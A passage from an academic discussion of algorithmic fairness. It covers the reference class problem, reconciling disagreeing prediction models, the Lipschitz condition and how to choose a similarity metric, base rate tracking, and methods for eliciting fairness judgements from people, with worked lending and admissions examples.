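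The example therefore counts against equal error rates for large groups as well as small ones. ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS compared black and white defendants who did not go on to reoffend, and nobody could have identified those defendants when the tool scored them. However, the defence works only if the algorithm made good use of the information it had. If wind records could have distinguished A's sunny days from its rainy ones, the mayor's complaint would be fair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that equalising error rates is sometimes a good idea. Their own proposal, multicalibration, instead requires accurate scores on every group that someone could have identified efficiently from the available data.

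### The reference class problem

Even when every group is large enough to measure, the auditor may not know which group's rate applies to a particular person. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a student called Karl who is about to sit a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams, and 40% of students fail statistics. Both rates can be accurate and both cover this exam, so it is unclear whether Karl's risk of failing it is 10%, 40% or something else.

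Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that all the main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, although people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. Roth and colleagues mention the Bayesian version, where the problem lies in choosing a prior, the probabilities a person assigns before seeing the data.

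Dawid considers Sam, whose life insurer wants to know his risk of dying within a year. The insurer can look up the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex and smoking, then add diet and exercise. Each new detail can change the rate, and the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle at some value before then. With enough detail it might go to 0 or 1, as the chance of heads might if somebody knew the position of every molecule in the coin and the thumb. He calls a group's rate an "individualized risk" when it is applied to one of its members, and he denies that an objective individual risk lies behind it.

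In medicine, the choice of group can affect treatment. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports that valid prediction methods can give very different risk estimates for the same patient because they use different risk factors. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on legal evidence, suggests choosing among classes with model selection theory, the part of statistics that compares competing models of the same data. This can give a court a principled reason to prefer one classification, based on how well it predicts over many cases, but it does not show that the resulting number is right for the person in court.

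Dawid also tries the other direction, from forecasts for individuals to rates in groups. A forecaster may use only a stated body of information, and must be right on average in every subset of cases that someone could pick out with that information. Dawid shows that any two forecasters who pass this test must agree more and more closely as the sequence of cases grows without limit. This does not determine any one person's risk, because changing the forecasts for a finite number of people does not affect whether a forecaster passes.

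A person's risk, including p*, also depends on the information used to define it. If a coarse model correctly gives a set of people a risk of 40%, a finer model can give them many different risks, as long as these average 40%. Similarly, if one lender sees applicants' bank statements and another does not, the two could give the same applicant different scores, with each score equal to that lender's own p*.

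Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability depends on a choice of what to leave out, even the probability of rolling a six. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, and Höltgen supposes that the figure came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Other doctors might have used other categories. On this view, probabilities are useful because they can predict how many events in a set will happen, even if no one knows which ones.

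Accuracy over a whole set is enough for a lender with 100 equal loans, who needs to know that 70 borrowers will repay. Höltgen notes that such accuracy is useful only to someone who cares equally about each event in the set. An applicant cares much more about their own loan than about the other 99.

### What reconciling two models can settle

Suppose two lenders have equally accurate models that disagree about many applicants. Roth and colleagues prove that this disagreement need not persist, because it identifies a group on which at least one model is wrong.

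Their procedure lists everyone whose two scores differ by more than a chosen amount ε, then divides the list into people whom the first model scores higher and people whom the second scores higher. Within each part, the models' average scores must differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average is off from the true average by ε/2 or more. If the part is large, the lenders can measure its average outcome and see which model is off.

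For example, take 10,000 past applicants and set ε at 0.1. The models disagree about 2,000 of them, and the first model gives the higher score to 1,200. Its average score for these 1,200 people is 0.70, and the second model's is 0.50. Of the 1,200, 660 repaid, a rate of 0.55. The first model is 0.15 too high on average, so the procedure subtracts 0.15 from its score for each of them. This lowers the model's mean squared error by the group's share of the applicants times the square of the correction, or 0.12 × 0.15² = 0.0027. The procedure then looks for the next large disagreement.

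Each correction lowers one model's squared error by at least a fixed amount. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, and it ends only when the two models' predictions differ by more than ε for less than a chosen share α of people. Both models are then at least as accurate as they were at the start, but they may no longer be of the original type. A decision tree, for instance, may become a tree plus a list of adjustments.

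The amount of data required does not depend on how complicated the models are or how much they record about each person. Roth and colleagues show that a fresh sample of order 1/(α³ε²) is enough, and call this remarkably small. That is true for loose agreement, but the sample becomes enormous as the agreement gets tighter. Ignoring constants and logarithms, agreement to within 5 points for about 95% of people takes around 3 million records, and agreement to within 1 point for about 99% takes around 10 billion. These amounts are sufficient, but the procedure may need fewer records in practice.

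Two models that agree can still both be wrong. In the world where God fixed the weather in advance, two forecasters who both say 50% every day agree with each other but are wrong every day. Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement, not truth. A third model can challenge the two that agree, and they show how one reserved set of data can be used to test a very large number of such challenges. But somebody has to propose a better model before the error can be found.

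The procedure also leaves some predictions in dispute. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They cannot say what his true probability is. They suggest that such people are few enough for a decision-maker to send their cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever score favours them. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, therefore distinguish the problem for one person, which statistical tools cannot solve, from the problem across many predictions, which those tools can make small.

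Who the remaining 1% are matters for fairness. Roth and colleagues prove that for a group with share μ of the population, the reconciled models' average scores differ by at most α/μ + ε. With α and ε both at 0.01, the limit is 11 points for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. For a minority that makes up 1%, there is no limit, since every member could be in Kasey's position. Sending all their cases to experts might help them, but it would not resolve the disagreement between the models.

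### Whether a finer prediction treats someone as an individual

A refused applicant might object that using any such score means judging her by what other people did. Adding attributes does not remove this objection, because even a score based on the finest group distinctions comes from other people's records.

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer replied to this kind of complaint by arguing that supposedly individual judgements are generalisations too. A loan officer who trusts an applicant because she answers interview questions directly is relying on a belief about how people who answer directly tend to behave. For Schauer, the choice is between better and worse generalisations. Binns takes a similar view of individual fairness in algorithms. Dawid warns that practitioners in medicine, law and psychiatry often have great confidence in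 their own assessments of individuals, which can be far from accurate.

In 2011, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a different standard, under which we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available to us, statistical or not. A lender can meet this standard with only three facts about an applicant if those are all it could reasonably get, but it fails with twenty if nobody reads the bank statements the applicant has offered.

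Under Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, the size of the group behind a score doesn't decide the matter. Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen both allow the use of statistics, and they are right that a ban on generalisation would rule out human judgement as well. But an uncomfortable consequence of Lippert-Rasmussen's standard is that if race helps to predict repayment, a lender that ignores it is leaving out relevant information. Anyone who objects to the use of race needs some other reason, such as the harm it does or the injustice that made race predictive.

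Using more detailed information also makes it harder for an auditor to show that a forecast is accurate, a trade-off Dawid describes. For decisions such as parole, he suggests that a statute could list the characteristics an assessment should use, and that a prisoner could appeal on the ground that the assessment left out something important about his case. Legislators would then have to decide which differences between prisoners should count, and data on reoffending could show only which differences help to predict it.

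## Why a similarity metric is hard to specify

A statute that listed the characteristics relevant to parole would still be far from specifying a similarity metric. The Lipschitz condition requires a distance for every pair of people, so somebody must also decide how much each characteristic counts and how large a difference in treatment it can justify. Dwork and colleagues call access to such a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expect any metric used in practice to be only society's best current approximation to the truth.

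### The decisions inside a metric

Suppose a lender scores three applicants from 0 to 1, where a higher score is better for the applicant. A has a low income and has never missed a payment. B has a high income and has never missed a payment. C has a high income and has missed two payments. The lender gives A 0.5 and gives B and C 0.8 each.

Whether these scores are fair depends on which traits count. In the table below, low and high incomes are a distance of 1 apart, as are zero and two missed payments.

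| Pair | Gap in score | Distance if only payment record counts | Distance if only income counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

If only payment record counts, A and B are alike, and the lender breaks the Lipschitz condition by scoring them 0.3 apart. If only income counts, the same scores satisfy the condition, because B and C are alike and have the same score, while A is far enough from both to justify the gap.

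A regulator who thinks both traits matter has to weight them. If income has weight w and payment record has weight 1 − w, the distance is w between A and B, 1 − w between B and C, and 1 between A and C. The lender's scores pass if w is at least 0.3. Two regulators who think both traits matter will still disagree about whether the lender treats A fairly if one sets w at 0.25 and the other at 0.35.

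They could also agree on traits and weights but disagree about scale. A regulator might hold that only income counts, but that no income difference justifies a gap of more than 20 points. She would set the distance between a low and a high income at 0.2 instead of 1, and the lender would fail.

Scale depends on how the regulator measures a difference in treatment. Dwork and colleagues discuss two measures. One is the difference between two people's chances, and the other is the logarithm of the largest ratio between their chances of any outcome. Raising someone's chance of seeing a job advertisement from 1% to 2% is a change of one percentage point, and so is raising it from 50% to 51%. On the ratio measure, the first change is about 0.69 and the second about 0.02. A regulator who worries about rare opportunities might prefer the ratio measure, but would then need different distances.

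She must also decide whether the treatment is the score or the decision based on it. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, notes that scores can satisfy the condition even when the decisions based on them do not. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, A is certain to be refused and B and C are certain to get a loan, so a gap of 0.3 in the scores becomes a gap of 1 in the probability of approval.

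B may have a complaint too, since C missed two payments and has the same score. The Lipschitz condition doesn't support this complaint, because it only limits how differently the lender may treat people. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, the philosopher Benjamin Eva describes an inverse condition, which requires the gap in treatment between two people to be at least as large as the distance between them. He thinks there is usually as much reason to accept it as the original. If both conditions hold, the gap must equal the distance for every pair, so any error in the metric becomes an error in the scores.

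Protected traits such as race raise a further difficulty. Eva observes that if the metric includes race, an algorithm may be able to treat two people differently when they differ only in race, which seems to be what the condition should prevent. If the metric excludes race, the regulator must decide what to do about traits that correlate with it, and how much correlation is too much. Income is one such trait wherever past discrimination has left one racial group poorer. A metric that weights income heavily then lets the lender score that group lower without recording anyone's race.

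Leaving race out of the metric also has a drawback. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, considers a university that wants to correct for bias in an admissions test. Its metric should count a black applicant with a score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, which it can do only by taking race into account.

### The moral judgement that comes first

Fleisher argues that nobody can build a suitable metric without first judging what it is fair to consider. He compares two universities, each of which trains an algorithm on its past admissions to find students who will succeed. At one, the algorithm learns to prefer white applicants to black applicants with otherwise equivalent files. Its predictions are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other university practices affirmative action by adding points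 to black applicants' test scores, so its algorithm learns to admit more of them. Each algorithm treats similar people similarly under some metric. Fleisher thinks the first use of race is plainly worse, but similarity doesn't explain why.

Dwork and colleagues can accept most of this. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the metric, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Who should supply it, and whether people's biases would distort it, is a separate problem. Fleisher rejects the claim that the condition defines fairness, but he does not conclude that the condition is false or useless. He is right, because the definition works only for someone who already knows which differences are fair to count.

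Once somebody has made a judgement about similarity, the condition can still apply it to many pairs. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, too many to consider one by one, but a regulator who decides that only payment record counts has set the distance for every pair.

Using a measure of similarity from another field still requires the moral judgement. Dwork and colleagues suggest AALIM as a starting point, though they say it does not provide the metric they need. AALIM is a cardiology project that compares patients by their heart scans, heart sounds and physicians' reports to help doctors diagnose them. Fleisher doubts that a measure made for such a purpose would suit a test of fairness. For example, two patients may have identical hearts, but if there is only one place in the operating theatre, it may matter that one has waited a year longer.

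### Values without a common scale

Fleisher also argues that some moral values have no common measure. Suppose an admissions officer can't choose between a gifted violinist and a promising chemist. If the two were equal in merit, any small improvement in one would settle the choice. But if the violinist wins another minor prize, the officer may reasonably remain undecided. Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening. Fleisher concludes that no distance metric can represent similarity when it depends on such values.

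One reply is that the officer can say the violinist and the chemist are far apart without ranking them. This helps with a single pair, but a metric must also combine differences in music and chemistry into one number for every other pair, so she has to decide how much weight to give each. Philosophers disagree about what follows when values share no scale. Sahlgren and Laitinen review three accounts of the problem and what each implies for decisions supported by machine learning.

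An officer who can't settle on one weight could require the Lipschitz condition to hold under every weight she finds reasonable, which means using the smallest resulting distance for each pair. In the lending example, suppose any weight on income between 0.3 and 0.6 is reasonable. The smallest distance is then 0.3 between A and B and 0.4 between B and C, so the lender's scores barely pass.

If every weight from 0 to 1 is reasonable, the smallest distance is 0 both between A and B and between B and C. All three applicants must then have the same score, even though A and C differ in both income and payment record. (Strictly, these distances are not a metric, because they break the rule that going from A to C directly can't be longer than going by way of B. Dwork and colleagues say that their definition does not need that rule.) A workable limit is still possible when the range of reasonable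 weights is narrow, but when the range is wide, a cautious regulator ends up demanding equal treatment for everyone.

In the preprint of *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2022) goes further and sees no clear reason why fairness should have the structure of a metric at all. He proposes, as an ideal for more practical measures to approximate, that judges weigh everything about each person and directly specify that person's chances of each outcome. He calls this Leibniz fairness, after the philosopher who thought ours the best of all possible worlds. For 400 applicants, the judges would set 400 chances instead of 79,800 distances. But they would leave the lender no freedom to pursue its own aims, and they would have to start again whenever a new applicant arrived, because the newcomer might change how they thought the others should be treated.

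### Is "treat like cases alike" an empty rule?

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued more generally in 1982 that the principle of treating likes alike has no content until some outside value determines which people are alike. Once we have that value, he thought, the principle is superfluous. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's claim that statements of equality reduce to simpler statements of rights.

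The objection that individual fairness is empty is hard to rebut, and Räz proves a version of it for the Lipschitz condition. If each person's file contains something unique, such as a fingerprint or a complete DNA sequence, and the metric sets the distance between any two different files to 1, then every possible set of scores satisfies the condition.

Other legal scholars accept at least part of Westen's case. Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, agrees that some decisions under the equal protection clause of the US constitution make sense only by appeal to values other than equality. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a paper on precedent, points out that a court following precedent often deems different cases alike because doing so serves some other goal. The paper therefore treats likeness as something a court can decide. Dwork and colleagues also allow for likeness to be decided.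 They expect that people will sometimes want to adjust a metric or make one up, and their method works with any metric.

Westen's claim that the principle is superfluous is weaker. The reply *In Defense of Equality* argues that he shows only that equality is insufficient by itself, and that we still need the principle to establish that differences in treatment matter.

We can test this reply with the three applicants. Suppose the outside value is a rule that anyone with no missed payments must score at least 0.8. A's score of 0.5 breaks the rule whatever B receives, so equality adds nothing, as Westen says. Now suppose the outside value is only that payment record is the one relevant trait. That does not determine what A's score should be. A score of 0.5 would be acceptable if B also had 0.5, so A has a complaint only because B has 0.8.

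Westen could describe this as A's right to be scored no lower than anyone with the same record. But that right is equality restated, and *In Defense of Equality* accuses him of hiding the concept this way. Another reply, *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, points out that his thesis is absolute, so a single counterexample would defeat it, and A's complaint looks like one.

In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that notions of fairness should rest on comparisons, and that any breach of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. The Lipschitz condition meets that standard when the metric is agreed, because A can prove a breach with two files, their scores and the distance between the files.

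### Learning the metric from data

A regulator who doesn't want to choose weights by hand might let an algorithm find them. It would look for the traits that best predict repayment, and two people would count as similar if they matched on those traits. Eva thinks Dwork and colleagues mean this when they suggest that machine learning could partly automate the work.

Eva objects that the auditor would then be using a second algorithm to judge the lender's, and the second might itself be unfair. To check the second with the Lipschitz condition, she would need another metric, perhaps from a third algorithm, and so on. She could instead stop at the second algorithm and define the distance between two people as the difference between its scores for them, but then it would pass automatically. Eva finds it artificial to switch to a different fairness test for the second algorithm, but also strange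 not to test it at all.

A regulator can escape the regress by choosing the permitted traits herself and using the data only to set their weights. This again requires the moral judgement that Fleisher describes, but it also guards against a danger that Eva points out. If group membership helps to predict the outcome, a purely predictive metric will probably use membership or something that correlates with it. It will then place members far from non-members, and the Lipschitz condition will permit the disparity the auditor was looking for. At Fleisher's first university, where racism makes race predictive, a learned metric would tend to permit the preference for white applicants.

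Eva's other objection is that equally accurate models can produce very different metrics. Suppose the three applicants represent types A, B and C, which are equal in size and have repayment rates of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.65. One model predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, and another predicts 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Each is off by 0.15 for two types and right for the third, so neither is more accurate. If distance is the difference in prediction, the lender's scores pass under the first model, which puts A and B 0.3 apart, but fail under the second, which puts them at distance 0. Eva doubts that there could be a principled way to choose between such models.

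In this example the models' disagreement can be resolved, because the types are large enough to measure. Roth and colleagues' procedure for reconciling models would correct both towards 0.65, 0.8 and 0.65. The distance between A and B would then be 0.15, and the lender's scores would fail under either model. Eva's objection still applies to people in groups too small to measure. Even if two models agreed about everybody's risk, risk might not be the right measure of similarity.

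### Gerrymandering with an agreed metric

Even if everyone agrees on the metric, a hostile lender or employer still has some freedom. Fleisher notes that a court system could raise every defendant's risk score by the same amount without changing the gaps between them. Räz replies that this need not be discrimination, because it does not single anyone out. He looks instead for changes that satisfy the fairness condition but mainly affect one group.

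One of them squeezes part of the scale. Take two groups of 100 job applicants whose scores already satisfy the condition.

| Old score | New score | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 20 | 60 |

The employer has lowered every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4, and every score above 0.5 by 0.1. No gap between two applicants has grown, so the condition still holds. But the average score falls by 8 points in group 1 and only 4 in group 2, because more of group 1 had scores in the middle.

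Räz's other method, which he calls folding, reverses part of the ranking. An employer who folds the scale between 0.5 and 0.6 keeps a score of 0.5 unchanged, turns 0.6 into 0.4, and lowers everything above 0.6 by 0.2. The applicant who had 0.6 now ranks below the one who had 0.5, and again no gap between two applicants' scores has grown. By choosing a range where one group is concentrated, the employer can rank that group's weaker candidates ahead of its stronger ones. This is a mild form of the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues wanted their definition to prevent.

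Räz acknowledges that these methods work only when the groups have different distributions of scores, and that they harm members of other groups who are in the affected range. An auditor could catch folding by checking that the order of the scores has not changed. Squeezing is harder to detect because it does not reverse anyone's position, but comparing group averages might reveal it. Group tests would therefore still be necessary even with a perfect metric.

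Räz also considers a rule that avoids choosing a metric by using outcomes alone. People with exactly the same chance of the outcome must receive the same prediction, and any two people with different chances are at distance 1. With only income and payment record on file, A and C both have a 65% chance of repaying, so the lender must treat them alike. If the lender adds bank balances, their chances might become 64% and 66%, and the rule would no longer require the lender to treat them alike. As the files become more detailed, fewer people share exactly the same chance.

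Räz uses such cases to argue against Binns's view that individual fairness cannot deliver individual justice, the assessment of each case on its own terms. He argues that if the files are detailed enough, the condition lets a decision-maker distinguish between any two people. That is true, but the condition only permits treating everyone differently and doesn't require considering each case, since a lender that drew scores at random would also satisfy it.

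### Observed features and the qualities behind them

A metric compares records, but the people who design it usually care about qualities that the records only indicate. A college may want to admit students with self-control and grit, for example, but have only indirect evidence, such as their answers to a questionnaire about self-control. In work that Binns summarises, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues (2016) called the features a decision-maker would ideally use the "construct space" and the features it can observe the "observed space".

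Two opposite assumptions connect these spaces. The first, called "what you see is what you get", is that the records accurately reflect the underlying qualities. The second, called "we're all equal", is that groups do not really differ in those qualities, and any difference in their records comes from structural bias. Such bias can make members of different groups look further apart than they are.

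Binns gives an example from lending in which bank clerks have been more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. Suppose B is a man and C is a woman. B's clean record might then omit two late payments that a clerk overlooked, and the two applicants could be equally reliable even though their records differ. The regulator can't tell from the records alone whether this happened. If similarity depends on payment record, she needs to know how the bank produced the records before she can set the distance between B and C.

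Binns uses this distinction to argue that group and individual fairness only appear to conflict. They seem to conflict when an employer adjusts its model to invite more women to interview, and a man loses his interview despite having very similar qualifications to a successful woman. Group fairness appears to favour the adjustment, and individual fairness appears to forbid it. Binns thinks the real disagreement is about why the groups differ, and that each answer has both an individual and a group version.

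| Assumed reason for the difference between groups | Individual version | Group version |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric on unadjusted records | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric on records adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

A college might conclude that adversity lowers the admissions test scores of applicants from a disadvantaged group by 100 points. It could then treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from outside it. A rejected applicant with a 1600 can't object that someone less qualified took his place unless he disputes the college's conclusion about adversity.

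The Earthmover theorem of Dwork and colleagues supports Binns here. If adding 100 points makes the two groups' scores match, the Earthmover distance between the groups is zero, and the Lipschitz condition implies statistical parity. If the college blames adversity for only half the difference, it adds 50 points. If its metric then treats the remaining 50 points as a distance of 0.1, the groups' acceptance rates can differ by at most ten percentage points. An adjusted metric can express such intermediate views, whereas statistical parity allows no gap.

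Agreement on how to treat groups still leaves open how to treat the individuals within them. The college gives 100 extra points to every member of the disadvantaged group, including a wealthy applicant who had private tutors, but none to an applicant from the other group who faced real hardship. A finer metric could correct this, and Binns suggests one that gives credit to a person who took an exam in a second language. Statistical parity would not help, because replacing an accepted applicant with a rejected one from the same group leaves that group's acceptance rate unchanged. The two approaches therefore protect different people, although Binns is right that they can rest on the same principles.

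### Base rate tracking

Eva proposes a criterion called base rate tracking, which applies the idea behind the Lipschitz condition to groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 60% of one group repay and 50% of another, the average scores must differ by 10 points. Eva also allows a version that uses ratios.

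Under this requirement, the score gap must be no larger than the gap in base rates, which is the Lipschitz condition applied to groups. The score gap must also be no smaller. Eva's example of a gap that is too small is a risk tool that gives women almost the same scores as men, although women reoffend much less often.

An auditor can apply this test to the lender without any metric for individuals. In the earlier example with three types of applicant, low-income applicants have an average score of 0.5 and 65% repay, while high-income applicants have an average score of 0.8 and 72.5% repay. The average scores differ by 0.3 but the repayment rates by only 0.075, so the lender fails. The lender also fails if the auditor groups applicants by payment record, because applicants with missed payments have a higher average score than those with none (0.8 against 0.65), although they repay less often.

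Eva argues that base rates provide a principled measure of how similar two groups are for a given task, and that no comparable measure exists for individuals. Using base rates avoids the dispute about weights, but somebody still has to decide which groups and which outcome to compare. The outcome may reflect injustice, as it would if clerks had recorded women's late payments more strictly than men's. Eva replies that a fairness criterion for predictions isn't meant to judge how people produced the data, and that a lender can correct for past injustice in its decisions. He adds that the Lipschitz condition would do no better, because a predictive metric would reflect the same injustice. That is true of a metric learned from outcomes, but a regulator who adjusts the metric by hand, as in the college example, could catch disparities that base rate tracking accepts.

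Base rate tracking also misses unfairness inside a group. If a lender swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group, the group's average does not change. Eva recommends also using other group criteria, such as calibration and equal error rates, which would reveal the problem if the lender swapped many scores. Suppose 50 members of a group deserve a score of 0.9 and 50 deserve 0.1. If the lender swaps them all, only 10% of those who score 0.9 will repay. If it swaps just one pair, the expected share is still 88.4%, which an auditor could not distinguish from chance variation. An auditor could detect even the single swap by checking the Lipschitz condition with a good metric.

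Base rate tracking also conflicts with some of the other criteria. Eva cites a proof by Stewart and colleagues that, outside trivial settings, it is incompatible with equal false positive and false negative rates. Calibration within groups, however, implies base rate tracking, because it makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. The reverse does not hold, since scores that are 10 points too high for everyone satisfy base rate tracking but are not calibrated.

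If the groups shrink to single people, each observed base rate is either 0 or 1. Suppose that A and B repay and C defaults. Base rate tracking then requires A and B to have the same score and C's score to be exactly 1 lower. This is possible only if the scores are 1, 1 and 0, so the lender must predict perfectly. If the auditor drops the requirement about C's score, people with the same outcome must still have the same score, but people with different outcomes may have any scores. Equal error rates produced the same crude metric for single people.

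Eva's definition also allows expected base rates, which for one person is the benchmark probability p*(x). Base rate tracking then requires

f(x) − f(y) = p*(x) − p*(y)

for every pair, so each score must equal p* plus a constant that is the same for everyone. The first half alone is the Lipschitz condition with the metric |p*(x) − p*(y)|. If A's chance of repaying is 0.65 and B's is 0.8, their scores may differ by at most 0.15.

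Eva does not claim to have solved the problem for individuals. He calls them statistically atomic, because one person has no internal rates to compare, and says he doesn't know what could make up for that. Applied to single people, base rate tracking yields a metric that depends only on each person's chance of the outcome. A college that chose to disregard how night work affects a student's chances would have to reject that metric.

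## Who should set the metric, and what happens when people are asked

If the college cannot derive its metric from outcomes, somebody has to choose one. Ideally, the chooser would have the authority to bind the college, the knowledge to interpret applicants' records, and no stake in the result, but none of the obvious candidates meets all three conditions.

### Who could choose

A lender knows most about its own loans, but the metric is meant to restrain the lender. A lender that set the distances itself could put every pair of applicants at distance 1 and treat them however it liked. Dwork and colleagues say their approach differs from much earlier work on fairness in being fundamentally sceptical of the firm. They therefore have a trusted "data owner" do the classifying, and the firm supplies only its loss function. In their advertising example, the data owner is the tracking network. Trusting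 the network is a large assumption, since its customers are firms like Capital One.

Dwork and colleagues expect either a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one. A regulator can compel a lender to use its metric and gains nothing from any particular loan. But it would need a separate metric for every task, and it can't be expert in all of them. A civil rights organisation may know how records are misleading about the people it represents, but it has less reason to look after everyone else and can't compel a lender to use its metric.

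Experts can correctly interpret records that would mislead an outsider. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) gives the example of academic hiring, where successful researchers in programming languages typically have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, and an experienced recruiter will allow for that. But this knowledge doesn't settle which differences are fair to count, and experts' time is expensive. Dwork and colleagues ask how many distances a panel of experts would have to supply before a computer could estimate the rest to within a given factor.

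The people being judged could also help choose the metric. Dwork and colleagues suggest that users of an online service might choose from a menu of metrics, each meant to protect certain attributes. They had not pursued the idea, and they ask whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different users. One difficulty is that every distance involves two people. If A picks a metric that puts her 0.1 from B, and B picks one that puts them 0.6 apart, the lender can honour A's choice only by keeping B's chances within 10 percentage points of hers. A also has an incentive to pick whichever metric puts her close to successful applicants.

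Eva raises a different objection. A member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that is not sensitive to racial bias. The algorithm could then pass on that metric and fail on others that are sensitive to it. Eva finds it strange to call the algorithm fair just because the person it judged chose that metric. He is right if the person's choice replaces the public metric. The objection is weaker if the choice can only add protection. The lender would then have to respect the smaller of the public distance and the chosen one, so the optimist would keep the protection that everyone else has.

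A panel of ordinary people has no stake in the individual case, but it knows little about lending or courts. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, argue that researchers should not be the only ones to define fairness, and that people who can't explain their idea of fairness can still recognise it in particular cases. They cite the tennis player James Blake, who said in 2018 that an umpire should have given Serena Williams the same soft warning he had received for worse language. Blake compared two cases without offering a theory of fairness. If such comparisons are enough, a regulator could ask experts, the public or the people affected to make them.

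### Building distances from easy questions

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes a way to build a metric from a limited number of questions. She imagines a "human fairness arbiter" who is honest, understands the task and has no explicit biases. The arbiter only has to answer questions about particular people, not describe the metric.

Some of the questions are relative, such as whether A is more like B or more like C. Others are numerical, such as how far apart A and B are on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilvento expects the relative questions to be much easier, because few people are used to giving consistent numbers, so her scheme uses as few numerical questions as possible.

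The scheme first picks one applicant, R, as a representative. The arbiter says whether R is more like applicant A or applicant B, and answers similar questions until a sorting algorithm has ranked everyone by distance from R. She then gives the numerical distances from R to the first and last people in the ranking. If these differ by more than a chosen error α, the algorithm splits the ranking in half, and she gives the distances from R to the people at the ends of each half. The splitting continues until the distances at the two ends of every stretch differ by at most α. The algorithm then assigns everyone in a stretch the distance of its first member.

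These distances set a lower limit on the distance between any two other applicants. If A is 0.2 from R and B is 0.5 from R, then A and B must be at least 0.3 apart. Otherwise the route from R to B by way of A would be shorter than the direct one. The scheme uses this lower limit as its estimate. An estimate that is too low makes the Lipschitz condition stricter than the arbiter intended, but it never permits a difference in treatment that she would forbid. (Rounding can push an estimate up by as much as α, which the designer can subtract.)

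The estimate can be much too low. If B and C are both 0.5 from R, the lower limit is 0, although the true distance could be as much as 1. The lender would then have to treat them identically. A second representative, S, may give a higher limit. If B is 0.1 from S and C is 0.6 from S, they are at least 0.5 apart, and the scheme keeps the larger limit.

Ilvento proves that randomly chosen representatives preserve many of the distances if enough people have close neighbours. In one of her illustrations, 31% of the population have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1. For a 95% chance of success, her formula then asks for

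(1/0.04) × ln(1/(0.04 × 0.05)) ≈ 155.4,

or 156 representatives. Ranking 1,000 applicants by distance from one representative takes about 9,000 relative questions, so 156 rankings would take about 1.4 million. The complete metric has only 499,500 distances, so here the scheme would replace half a million hard questions with nearly three times as many easy ones. The comparison improves as the population grows, because the number of pairs rises much faster than the number of questions needed for ranking. But no panel could answer hundreds of millions of questions either. Ilvento's arbiter therefore judges only a sample, and a learning algorithm extends her answers to everyone else. This works only if the algorithm can learn to tell who lies within a given distance of each representative.

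Ilvento says her guarantees are conservative and that a few well-chosen representatives might be enough. She points out that nobody comparing college applications can keep every grade and essay in mind. An arbiter probably relies on a simpler picture, perhaps of talent and work ethic. If so, a handful of representatives could locate every applicant, much as distances from three landmarks fix a point on a map.

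The basic scheme also assumes that the arbiter never contradicts herself or changes her mind, and that several arbiters would all agree. A relaxed version lets her say that a comparison is too close to judge and allows for errors in her numbers.

### Asking only who should be treated alike

Lahoti and colleagues doubt that people can say how similar two individuals are, even roughly, so they ask judges only which people are equally deserving and link each such pair in a network. An algorithm then builds a new description of every person, giving linked people similar descriptions while preserving as much of the original data as it can. A lender can train any ordinary model on these descriptions. The judges need to compare only a sample of past cases, because the algorithm can describe new applicants from their files.

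For each pair of people, Jung and colleagues let a judge require the same treatment for both, require that the first do at least as well as the second, require the reverse, or impose no requirement. The judge can therefore say which person should do better, which the Lipschitz condition cannot express. Someone who thinks only payment record matters could require the lender to treat B at least as well as C, which would rule out a lender that reversed its decisions.

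The judges may give inconsistent answers, and the algorithm does not have to satisfy all of them. It looks for the most accurate model whose average violation stays below a limit. Suppose 60% of the judges say that A should do at least as well as B, but the model gives A a 50% chance of a loan and B an 80% chance. If the algorithm allows gaps of up to 10 points, this 30-point gap is 20 points too large, and the violation is 0.2 times 0.6, or 0.12. The algorithm averages the violations over all the ordered pairs that the judges considered.

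That average can stay within its limit even when one person is seriously wronged. With 200 ordered pairs and a limit of 0.01, the model could be certain to accept one applicant and refuse another, even though every judge wanted the second to do at least as well as the first. That pair would add at most 1/200, or 0.005, to the average. The limit therefore leaves an applicant in much the same position as the average member of a group under group fairness.

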